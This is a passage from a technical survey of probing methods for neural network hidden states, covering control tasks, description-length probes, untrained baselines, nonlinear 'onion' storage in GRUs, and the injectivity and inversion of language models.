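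With 1,000 components per state, a linear classifier can fit any yes-or-no labels on 1,000 states, and it can fit random labels on 2,000 states half the time. It would still be right only 50% of the time on new random labels. Regression has the same weakness, since a readout with as many weights as there are time steps can usually fit any target curve exactly. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore no evidence about the network until the examples far outnumber the weights.

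Cover also asked how often a successful fit determines the label of a new point. He calls the point ambiguous if some separating hyperplanes put it on one side and some on the other. For random labels that happen to be separable, the probability of this is C(N, d)/C(N, d+1) if the hyperplane need not pass through the origin. When d is large, the probability stays near 1 until N reaches 2d, and it is still about one in nine with ten training points per dimension. Ambiguity is usually less common with real categories because their members cluster together, which Cover's calculation deliberately ignores. Held-out examples test whether the states have this kind of structure.

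### Control tasks

A decoder may score well on held-out sentences by memorising each word's tag. The word "the" occurs in both the training and the test sentences, so a decoder that recognises it and has memorised its tag will label it correctly without using any grammatical structure in the states. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags to each distinct word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated newspaper text, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A decoder can beat chance on this control task only by identifying the word from its hidden state and recalling the arbitrary tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the control task.

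The hidden states came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model of 2018 whose recurrent layers process each sentence in both directions.

| Decoder | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

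The large nonlinear decoder scored a tenth of a point higher than the plain linear readout on the real tags and more than twenty points higher on the arbitrary ones. That is a good argument for linear readouts, though the plain linear readout also got 71.2% of the arbitrary tags right. Limiting it to rank 10, which makes all 45 outputs depend on ten weighted sums of the state, reduced the memorising and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags.

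The linear and nonlinear decoders also made different errors. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the nonlinear decoder often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear one made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear decoder found signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and combined them itself. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

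Critics dispute what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible decoder just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that the states cannot contain random labels, so the decoder alone must produce the control score.

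That assumption fails, which matters for any claim about retention. A state could have one component for each word in the vocabulary, equal to 1 when that word is present and 0 otherwise. A linear readout of this state could assign any tag to any word in its training data, so its control score would be very high and its selectivity poor, although the state retains the word perfectly. A high control score is evidence that the state retains the identity of the word. Selectivity is informative about whether the states arrange words by grammar, but a low value does not show that the network has lost its input.

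Selectivity is still a standard baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes a high value to mean that the states encode the property. This is slightly too strong, because a decoder can also be selective by reading a different feature that correlates with the property.

### Counting bits instead of errors

Two decoders can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If a decoder assigns probability p to the correct label, the sender can encode that label in −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and 6.6 bits for p = 0.01. The receiver does not have the trained decoder, so the total must also include the bits needed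 to convey it.

Their "online code" does this indirectly. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels with no decoder, at log₂ 45 or about 5.5 bits each. Sender and receiver then train identical decoders on those labels and use them to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode a larger block, and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

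Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and pᵢ is the probability that the decoder trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels of the next one. If the tags follow a simple pattern in the states, the decoder learns it from a few examples and the labels in later blocks can be encoded in few bits. The code for each block stays long for many more blocks if the decoder has to memorise words one by one.

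On ELMo's first layer, a decoder with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the control task. The code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits, or about 0.1 and 0.55 bits per tag. The word vectors that ELMo feeds into its recurrent layers contain no context, which real tags sometimes require and control tags never do. On these vectors, the decoder was more accurate on the control task (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code was still longer for the control task (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten decoder settings on these vectors, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. A second method, which directly counts the decoder's weights in the code length, gave similar results.

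Voita and Titov used nonlinear decoders, but the online code works the same way for a linear readout. It largely removes the need to search for a decoder of the right size. It doesn't show where the pattern in the states came from, because a pattern already in the input shortens the code just as well as one the network learned.

### When the input already gives the answer

An input-only baseline trains a decoder on the raw input, without the network. For part-of-speech tagging, the simplest version is a lookup table. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, gave each word in the Penn Treebank its most frequent tag from the training sentences, which was correct 89.9% of the time. This makes an accuracy of 97% less impressive, because only about the last ten points can depend on anything outside the word itself.

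The natural baseline for a memory test is a decoder that receives the present input but nothing from the past. Gupta and Tabas (2026) used such baselines with music in *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*. They represented each chord in 700 works by Bach as twelve binary values, one for each note of the scale regardless of octave. They added random noise with standard deviation σ and trained recurrent networks to recover the clean present chord, without rewarding prediction. They then froze the networks and trained a linear readout, with a sigmoid on each output, to predict the next chord from the hidden state.

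Two memoryless decoders served as baselines. One predicted the next chord from the current noisy chord, the same input the network received at that step. The other used the clean chord, which the network never received, so it was much harder to beat. At noise levels (σ) of 0.1 or less, the readout from a 64-unit network did about as well as the clean-chord decoder. It did better between 0.15 and 0.4, but the advantage disappeared at higher noise.

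Gupta and Tabas convincingly explain the middle range of noise levels. When σ is below 0.15, a single noisy chord is enough to identify the clean one more than 99% of the time, so a network trained to clean up the current chord gains little from using earlier ones. Above 0.4, the figure falls below 27%, and the input is too noisy for the network to learn the patterns of the music. At low noise, the readout still predicts the next chord reasonably well, and without the baseline a reader could easily mistake this for evidence of memory.

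They applied a stricter baseline to a different target, the prediction error, which is the difference between the clean present chord and the readout's earlier prediction of it. They compared a linear decoder of the network's state with a linear decoder of the present and previous noisy chords. At σ = 0.25, the state decoder did better in all 140 test compositions, so the state gave a better estimate of the error than a weighted sum of the last two inputs could. The comparison somewhat favours the state, because the target depends on a prediction that came from the network's own previous state.

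Gupta and Tabas's memoryless decoders were linear, but a recurrent network can also respond to combinations of notes within the present chord, so some of its advantage might come from that rather than from earlier chords. They concede this possibility for the cleaning task, but think memory is more likely because the advantage grew with noise over most of the range. A nonlinear decoder of the present input would have tested the possibility directly. They also did not include an untrained network, which would presumably have carried some trace of earlier chords too.

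### The untrained twin

An untrained twin has the same architecture as the trained network but random weights. The researcher gives both networks the same inputs and trains the same type of decoder on each network's states. If a decoder reaches a given accuracy on the twin's states, training the network was not necessary to reach that accuracy.

Zhang and Bowman found that untrained twins do surprisingly well. They used LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what to keep, and set every weight in the untrained ones to a random value between −0.1 and 0.1. Their decoder was not linear, because it had a hidden layer of 1,000 units. They tested part-of-speech tagging and supertagging, which assigns each word one of 1,327 labels that describe how it combines with its neighbours. The table compares the first layer of an untrained LSTM with the better layer of their language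 model trained on 63 million sentences.

| Decoder training data | Part of speech, untrained | Part of speech, trained | Supertags, untrained | Supertags, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.7% | 96.9% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 96.1% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| 1% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 60.9% | 83.9% |

Training the network seems to add 3 points on parts of speech when the decoder learns from all the data, and 20 points when it learns from 1%, although the trained and untrained networks are the same in both cases. With 1% of the data, the untrained network falls below the lookup table, which scores 81.8% on parts of speech and 62.3% on supertags. Anyone who reports a gap between a trained network and an untrained one should therefore report how much data the decoder had.

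Zhang and Bowman suspected that a decoder with plenty of data learns to identify the neighbouring words from an untrained LSTM's random states and memorises which tags go with which combinations of words. To check, they trained decoders to name a nearby word from the state, choosing among about 1,000 fairly common words. The untrained LSTMs did better than every trained one. Zhang and Bowman concluded that the trained networks' success at tagging comes from real syntactic features, since those networks' states were worse for identifying neighbours but better for tagging.

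The same result supports the reservoir view of the score. The untrained network retained more about the neighbouring words than the trained ones did, at least in a form that this decoder could use. Zhang and Bowman place their baseline in the tradition of reservoir computing. An untrained twin that scores as well as the trained network is a serious objection to the claim that the network learned grammar, but not to the claim that the states retain the input.

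Hewitt and Liang ran a similar comparison with linear readouts. Their twin was an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Hidden states | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained twin | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than the twin. But arbitrary tags are hardest to memorise from that layer's states, so its readout probably relied less on word identity and more on grammatical structure. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the twin fell further behind, scoring 79.9% against 89.7% for ELMo's first layer and 84.5% for its second. The decoder for this task was bilinear because it had to compare two states. The twin's word vectors were trained and already contained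 a good deal about parts of speech, so comparing ELMo with the twin tests only what the trained recurrent layers add.

Voita and Titov likewise kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices. On a larger set of part-of-speech data, the first trained layer scored 97.8% and the random one 95.7%. The code lengths differed more, at 192 and 294 kilobits. The code length for the word vectors alone was 462 kilobits, so even random layers helped, presumably by mixing in information from neighbouring words. Random encoders of whole sentences also do surprisingly well.

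### When the target correlates with something else

Many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category. If a state retained only the word's identity, a decoder could still learn to name the category, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network represents grammar. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the probe to address this problem. Their Encoding Probe uses ridge regression to predict the hidden state from a list of features, and they measure the fraction of the state's variance left unexplained. They then remove one group of features, refit the regression and measure how much that fraction rises. If the states contained only word identity, and the word features captured it fully, removing the grammatical features would not raise the fraction.

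Shen and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words, and on two versions of the speech model wav2vec2. Removing the word features raised the unexplained variance most, but removing the syntactic features while keeping the word features also raised it in all three models. They conclude that correlations with words cannot fully explain the success of syntactic probes.

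This is good evidence, though I would be cautious about how much of the effect is grammar.

 

Part of the rise may reflect word position, because the syntactic features included each word's position and the sentence's length, and BERT adds a position-dependent vector to every token at its input. The word features were fixed word vectors, which represent word identity imperfectly, so some of the effect attributed to the syntactic features may also come from information about individual words.

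Decoding and encoding gave different results in the speech experiments. A linear decoder of wav2vec2's states identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. In the encoding analysis, however, removing the phonetic features raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker's identity did. In a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers, a decoder could still identify speech sounds from the top layers at better than the baseline rate, although phonetic features explained almost none of the variance there. The decoder's result is the relevant one for a claim about retention, because a fact can take up a tiny part of the state and still be recoverable. Neither decoding nor encoding shows whether the network uses the fact; testing that requires an intervention.

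A correlated feature can also be as simple as position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any link between a label and its particular state.

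The paper scores its probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone cannot explain these margins, because the control decoder could use position too.

### A target that stays at chance

Hewitt and Liang's linear readout scored 71.2% on arbitrary labels largely because words recur. When the inputs are long random sequences, memorising them doesn't help, and a decoder's score on a target that the states lack can drop to chance. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, for example, Zhang and Li (2026) trained transformers to track a running product, such as the arrangement of four objects after a series of random shuffles. In one case, the 12 possible arrangements fell into three classes of four.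 Late in the sequence, the model predicted the correct class 99.96% of the time and the exact arrangement 24.98% of the time, about what it would score by guessing among the four members of the correct class.

Linear probes of the hidden states also recovered the class but stayed near chance on which member of the class was correct. Both targets are functions of the same running product, so a decoder that could compute the product would have recovered the member too. The probes' failure to do so makes it much more credible that the class came from the network's states. The states could still hold the member in a nonlinear form that a linear probe would miss, but the model's output shows no sign of this. Within the correct class, its probabilities differed from uniform by an average of only 0.00023 bits.

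## The case that a linear decoder misses much of what is retained

A linear readout can fail because the network has lost the information, or because the network's state holds it in a form that no weighted sum can extract. The readout's score alone does not distinguish the two, since it gives only a lower bound on the information in the state. The true amount can be much higher, even in a network with a single unit.

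### A whole history in one number

Let the unit divide its old value by three and add the new input, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

x(t) = x(t−1)/3 + u(t) = u(t) + u(t−1)/3 + u(t−2)/9 + …

The base-3 digits of this state are the inputs, with the present input before the point and the earlier ones after it, newest first. If the unit starts at zero and receives 1, 0, 1 and 1, its successive states are 1, 0.333, 1.111 and 1.370. The last of these is 1.101 in base 3, which gives the four inputs in reverse order.

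The present input can always be determined from the state, because all the older inputs together add at most 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1/2. The state is therefore at least 1 if the present input is 1, and at most 1/2 if it is 0. A decoder can identify the input by comparing the state with 0.75, then subtract it and multiply the remainder by three to get the previous state. Starting from 1.370, the first step gives an input of 1 and a previous state of 1.111. The next gives an input of 1 and a state of 0.333, the third gives an input of 0 and a state of 1, and the last gives an input of 1. In exact arithmetic, the decoder can recover inputs from arbitrarily far back.

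A linear readout does much worse. The unit is linear with a = 1/3, so the earlier formula m(k) = (1 − a²)a²ᵏ gives the share of each input's variance that the readout explains. Adding a single threshold could also turn the readout into a classifier.

| Input to recover | Variance explained by a linear readout | Best accuracy with one threshold | Accuracy when reading digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.89 | 100% | 100% |
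| One step back | 0.10 | 75% | 100% |
| Two steps back | 0.01 | 62.5% | 100% |
| Three steps back | 0.001 | 56.25% | 100% |

The threshold fails because the answers alternate. The possible states, ordered by size, fall into four groups, for which the previous input was 0, 1, 0 and 1. A single threshold gets at most three of the four groups right, and the number of groups doubles with each further step back.

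The explained variances over all delays add up to a memory capacity of 1, as they do for any single linear unit. Memory capacity is therefore the same for a unit that retains its entire history as for one that retains only the present input.

Larger networks have a similar gap when most inputs are zero. Their memory capacity cannot exceed the number of units, but *Context-dependent representation in recurrent neural networks* (2015) cites a proof that linear networks can retain exponentially long sequences of such sparse inputs. If only one past input was nonzero, the state lies along that input's direction, and a nonlinear decoder can find the input by checking which direction fits, even if there are far more directions than units.

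### What noise does to the digits

The base-3 decoder needs an accurate reading of the state. Two histories that first differ k steps back can produce states only 3⁻ᵏ/2 apart, so the decoder is guaranteed to recover the input k steps back only if the error in its reading is below 3⁻ᵏ/4.

| Largest error in the reading | Inputs that the decoder always recovers |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 6 |
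| 0.000001 | 12 |

Making the reading a thousand times more accurate adds only about six inputs. Rounding also limits the number of inputs. A standard 64-bit number holds about 33 of these digits, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural networks, holds about five.

This hardly affects the linear readout. Random errors of up to 0.01 lower its score for the present input by about 0.0001, because it never used the fine digits.

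More generally, any network that steadily shrinks differences between states has this problem. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) gives the example of a long run of the letter b, with or without an a at the start. If the run is long enough, no output function can distinguish the network's two final states.

The best argument for caring about easy readability is that a memory stored only in the thirtieth digit is useless to a physical device, or to a later layer that works in 16 bits. But a memory can be hard to read linearly without being fragile. In the earlier example, one unit holds s and another holds s times u, where both s and u are +1 or −1. No weighted sum of the units recovers u, but the sign of their product does, even if each reading is off by 0.9. Conversely, two linear units with nearly equal decay rates hold linearly decodable information in a tiny difference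 that rounding can destroy. Testing whether a memory is robust therefore requires adding noise, whichever decoder is used.

### Networks that learn to store by magnitude

Training can produce a code much like the base-3 one. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols drawn from a set of 30. Each network read the whole sequence and then a start marker, after which it output the symbols in order, taking each output as its next input. All the networks learned the task, and the smallest repeated 95% of the test sequences exactly.

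Csordás and colleagues then froze the networks and trained several decoders to recover the sequence from the state at the end of the input. The table gives each decoder's accuracy.

| Units in the GRU | Linear readout | Nonlinear network (MLP) | Purpose-built "onion" decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1% | 2% | 92% |
| 64 | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 256 | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 512 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
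| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

(These figures probably count whole sequences, since guessing a single symbol would succeed 3.3% of the time. The linear readout may have got some individual symbols right.)

The 64-unit network repeats 97% of sequences, so its final state retains them. Anyone who relied on the linear readout would have concluded that it retained almost nothing, and adding an ordinary nonlinear decoder would hardly have helped.

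A toy model in the paper shows how the storage works. Each symbol has a vector, and the state is a sum in which each successive vector is scaled down further:

h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃ + …

The first symbol dominates the sum, so the output layer can identify it. The network then receives that symbol back as input and subtracts its vector, which leaves the second symbol as the largest. This is the base-3 procedure with the oldest item on top. Csordás and colleagues call it an onion representation, because the network peels off one layer to reach the next. A symbol's vector has the same direction at every position and only its size changes, so no fixed direction in the state corresponds to "the third symbol". The onion decoder also peels off one symbol at a time, using a small nonlinear classifier to identify each symbol and learned scales to subtract it.

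Lack of space is part of the explanation, since 30 symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, which is a lot to keep apart in 64 dimensions. It can't be the whole explanation, because the linear readout reached 89% on 64-unit GRUs trained to repeat the sequence without receiving their own outputs as input. The onion code seems to depend on receiving those outputs, which make the peeling possible.

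The onion decoder could have learned a scheme that the network does not use. To check, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace one stored symbol by adding the scaled difference between two symbol vectors to the state. In the 64-unit networks, this changed the repeated sequence as intended 87% of the time. Swapping linear subspaces worked at most 1% of the time.

It is not known whether large language models store anything this way. Csordás and colleagues suspect that they might, because these models have to fit a huge number of features into a limited number of dimensions, but the larger GRUs in their own experiments moved towards linear storage. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the onion result as a counterexample to the strong claim that networks represent all features as linear directions. The result does not contradict the weaker claim that networks represent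 some features linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also weakens the case against linear decoders somewhat. It proves that nonlinear decoders can recover more from linearly stored features than linear ones can, but also that the number of features accessible to a linear decoder can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Nearly everything is in the state

A more radical objection to probing starts from the data processing inequality. Let S be a sentence, R the states that a network computes from it, and T some property of the sentence, such as the part of speech of its third word. Then

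I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Computation cannot add information about T that the sentence lacked.

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues use this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* to question the purpose of probing. If no two sentences ever produce the same states, one can work out the sentence from the states, so by the same inequality the sentence cannot contain more information about T than the states do. The two amounts must therefore be equal. BERT's states would then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence, however well or badly BERT had been trained. A perfect decoder would show nothing about BERT, only how far English sentences determine their parts of speech.

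The paper also makes the idea of a lower bound precise. If a decoder's average loss in bits is L, then

H(T) − L = I(T; R) − D

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T before seeing the state, and D measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the correct ones. D is never negative, so the left side never exceeds the true information, provided one measures the loss on enough fresh data. A more accurate decoder brings the estimate closer to the truth. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate decoder available, however complex, and reject the usual preference for simple ones.

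Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that even strong decoders fall well short of recovering all the information retained. They trained deep nonlinear decoders to recover parts of speech in eleven languages, from BERT's states and from fixed word vectors that ignore context. If the states identify the word, they cannot contain less information about its part of speech than the word vector does. Yet in six of the eleven languages the estimate was lower for BERT. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and only 0.23 with the word vectors. The proof uses a decoder of unlimited power, which nobody can train, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data.

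The argument assumes that different sentences produce different states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for the last-token state of transformers that generate text, a class that excludes BERT. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their last-token states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, a kind of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The paper rules out the first case by constructing, for each pair of prompts, one setting of the weights that gives them different states. Random initial weights therefore separate all prompts with probability one. Gradient descent preserves this because its steps cannot map a region with volume into a set with none.

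The theorem has exceptions, such as a model in which two tokens have identical vectors, but they almost never arise unless someone builds them deliberately. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in several models and found no two identical. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 at the last.

This seems to settle whether the information is present, but it also makes the question much less interesting. The theorem already holds for random weights, so an untrained model with the same architecture retains the prompt just as completely as the trained one. The presence of information therefore isn't evidence of what training achieved. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing", which is correct for exact real numbers.

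Actual states have limited precision. In GPT-2 small, a state has 768 components, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. A prompt of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, can carry about 16,000 bits, so some long prompts must share a last state at that precision. The theorem, like the base-3 unit, avoids this limit by relying on numbers with infinitely many digits.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured how close real models come to such collisions. He sampled prompts for LLaMA-3 and Qwen models and rounded the models' states after the fact. No two prompts collided at 8 bits, but some did at 4 bits, mostly in the deepest layers. For the pairs that were hardest to separate, the distance between states per changed token also tended to shrink as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens. Ordinary text is thus nowhere near the limit at normal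 precision, though longer contexts leave less of a margin.

### Recovering the text

Distinct states guarantee that an inverse exists but don't provide a way to find it. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm, SIPIT, that finds it when the states at every position are available. Because of the causal mask, the first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs the model on one candidate token at a time until the computed state matches the recorded one. It keeps that token and moves on to the next position. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

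SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the states of GPT-2 small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also recovered them all but took over an hour per prompt. One in ten of the prompts consisted of random tokens, so the success did not depend on patterns in English.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a different search on the same model, using 10-token prompts from web text. At each position, the method adjusts a continuous vector until the model's predicted state is close to the recorded one. It then runs the model on the real tokens nearest to that vector and keeps the first one that reproduces the recorded state.

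| Search steps per token | Candidate tokens | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

The rise from 66.9% to 97.5% probably came from both the larger number of candidates and the doubled number of steps, though Słowikowski and Majewski credit the candidates. In a separate test with 2,000 candidates, 2,000 steps were enough to reach about 84%. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and was 47 times faster than the most accurate of these settings.

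The frozen model was the same in every row of the table, and only the effort spent on decoding changed. The 35% figure therefore greatly understates what GPT-2 retains. The most frequent errors were on common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and the comma, whose vectors lie close together. Rarer words were much easier to recover.

These methods avoid the main weakness of trained decoders, which can learn to guess. SIPIT involves no training and confirms each token by matching states. Słowikowski and Majewski could tell when a recovery had gone wrong, even without the original text, because the mismatch between states jumped by many orders of magnitude. However, both methods need the model's full weights.

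Both also use the whole sequence of states, so they need each state only to recover its own token, given the tokens before it. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the last state alone is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. Their experiments therefore do not show that anyone can recover the early tokens from a language model's last state in practice.

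### Information that a given decoder can use

If nearly everything is present, the amount that a limited decoder can extract may be the more useful thing to measure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define it as follows. Choose a family V of allowed decoders. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average loss that any of them can achieve on the target Y without seeing the state, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest loss after seeing the state X. The usable information is the difference:

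I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

V-information measures how much the network's state helps decoders from a family V predict a target. If V contains every possible decoder, it is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear readouts with Gaussian errors of variance 1/2, it equals the share of the target's variance that the readout explains, multiplied by that variance. The memory function m(k) is this share when the target is the input from k steps ago. A linear score therefore measures the linearly usable information directly, but it is a poor estimate of the total information.

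Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality, and Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message adds no information in the ordinary sense but makes much more of it usable. Similarly, the later layers of the image classifier that Alain and Bengio probed make more information usable by a linear readout without adding any.

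It is also much easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to measure from samples when the vectors have many dimensions. For linear readouts with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, and their bound depends on the vectors' norms rather than their number of dimensions.

Pimentel and colleagues concede that BERT may make grammar easier to extract. They urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously and cite Xu and colleagues' work as a possible attempt. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly considers difficulty when defining invertibility. Since every language model is invertible on a restricted set of inputs, the paper calls a model invertible only if finding and computing the inverse is feasible.

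The theory does not determine which family of decoders to use, and it gives no reason to prefer linear ones. The most sensible choice depends on what will read the state. For a reservoir with a linear output, the linear score is the right measure. For the 64-unit GRU, the 1% correctly measures what a linear readout can use, but it is a very poor measure of the network's memory because the network reads its own state by peeling.

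### What a nonlinear decoder adds

A nonlinear decoder can recover information that a linear one misses, but its success is harder to interpret because the decoder may have done part of the computation itself. For example, if it outputs the product of two past inputs, the network may have retained only the inputs, and the decoder may have multiplied them.

This ambiguity matters little when the target is a random past input, which no decoder can compute from anything else. A nonlinear decoder is therefore the better test of pure retention. The ambiguity becomes a problem for targets that can be computed from the input, such as grammatical roles or the result of a calculation.

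*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines a related method that maps a network's states onto the steps of a proposed algorithm and tests the map by swapping values between inputs. Nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, even when the network itself did worse. Linear maps followed the network's performance more closely, though they too sometimes scored higher than the network. The paper leans toward the linear result but acknowledges that it cannot formally justify this preference.

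One way to avoid this problem is to measure shared information without training a decoder on labels. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compress groups of hidden states into a small set of discrete codes, then calculate the mutual information between the codes from how often pairs of them occur together. Since no classifier is trained on labels, none can learn the task itself. But the compression discards information, so the result is again only a lower bound on what the original states share, and they use it only to compare values within the same experiment.

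A nonlinear decoder's failure also doesn't prove that the information is absent. The ordinary nonlinear network recovered 4% of sequences from the 64-unit GRU, while the onion decoder recovered 97% from the same states. The onion decoder succeeded because Csordás and colleagues had noticed the GRU's gates closing gradually, guessed how it stored the symbols, and designed the decoder to match.

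## Predicting masked and past tokens from frozen states

In a masked-token test, the researcher hides one word of a text, runs the rest through the frozen network, and trains a linear readout to turn a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In "She put the milk back in the ___", a good readout gives "fridge" a high score.

The network never received the masked word "fridge", so it cannot have retained it. It may have retained "milk" and "put", but predicting "fridge" from them also requires knowing that these words go together. A masked-token score therefore depends on both retained context and knowledge of the language, and that knowledge may be in the network's frozen weights or in the readout. A recall test is more direct, because the readout has to identify a token that the network received some steps earlier. If the tokens are random, the readout can get the answer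 only from the state.

In an untrained network it can only sit in the readout, since random weights contain nothing about English. For a reservoir with linear units, one can write down exactly what the readout learns. The state is a sum of traces of past tokens, so the score for a candidate token v is also a sum:

score(v) = b(v) + S₀(v, present token) + S₁(v, token one step back) + …, where Sₖ = AWᵏV

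Each Sₖ is a table with one entry for every pair of tokens, and the readout adds up the entries that match the context. Therefore, at a given distance, "milk" raises the score of "fridge" by a fixed amount, whatever the other words are. The readout cannot learn that "hot dog" has a meaning that "hot" and "dog" lack separately. To capture such meanings, the network itself has to respond to combinations of words, which requires nonlinear units.

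### Which states have seen the words to the right

The words after a blank often matter as much as the words before it, as in "The ___ barked". In a network that reads from left to right, the state at the blank depends only on the words before it, so the test becomes next-token prediction. The state at the end of the sentence depends on the words on both sides, but a readout from it works only if the network has retained the earlier words and the position of the blank while reading the rest. Another option is to run a second network from right to left and join its state just after the blank to the first network's state just before it.

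Transformers without a causal mask, such as BERT, avoid the problem, so researchers usually decode the state at the blank itself.

No position receives the masked token as input, so joining the states of all positions cannot reveal it as it would a visible token. But the same word may occur elsewhere in the text, as a character's name does in a story, and the readout may then be recovering the word from that occurrence rather than inferring it.

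### What different scores would mean

Suppose an alphabet has ten symbols and the hidden symbol comes last, so all the context is on its left. The table compares three ways of generating the strings. In the second and third, the rule applies 80% of the time, and the symbol is random otherwise.

| How each symbol arises | Blind guess | Most frequent symbol | Decoder that knows only the previous symbol | Decoder that knows the whole string |
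|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| From the previous symbol, by a fixed rule | 10% | 10% | 82% | 82% |
| As a copy of the symbol five steps back | 10% | 10% | 10% | 82% |

On the random strings, a readout could recall the shown symbols with 100% accuracy, but even a perfect memory of them would not help it predict a hidden symbol. A score of 82% on the second kind of string shows only that the state contains the latest symbol, while on the third kind it shows that the network retained a symbol for five steps.

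Natural text mixes all three. A readout can match the most-frequent-token baseline using its constant b alone. If it only matches a baseline built from counts of neighbouring words, the state need not contain anything beyond those neighbours. A higher score suggests that the network carried older words forward or combined several words. If a readout recalled random strings well but predicted masked tokens poorly, that would suggest the network has memory but does little to help a linear readout use it. A trained network might show the reverse, since training can discard details that do not help to predict text. For example, Zhang and Bowman's trained LSTMs were worse than untrained ones at identifying neighbouring words.

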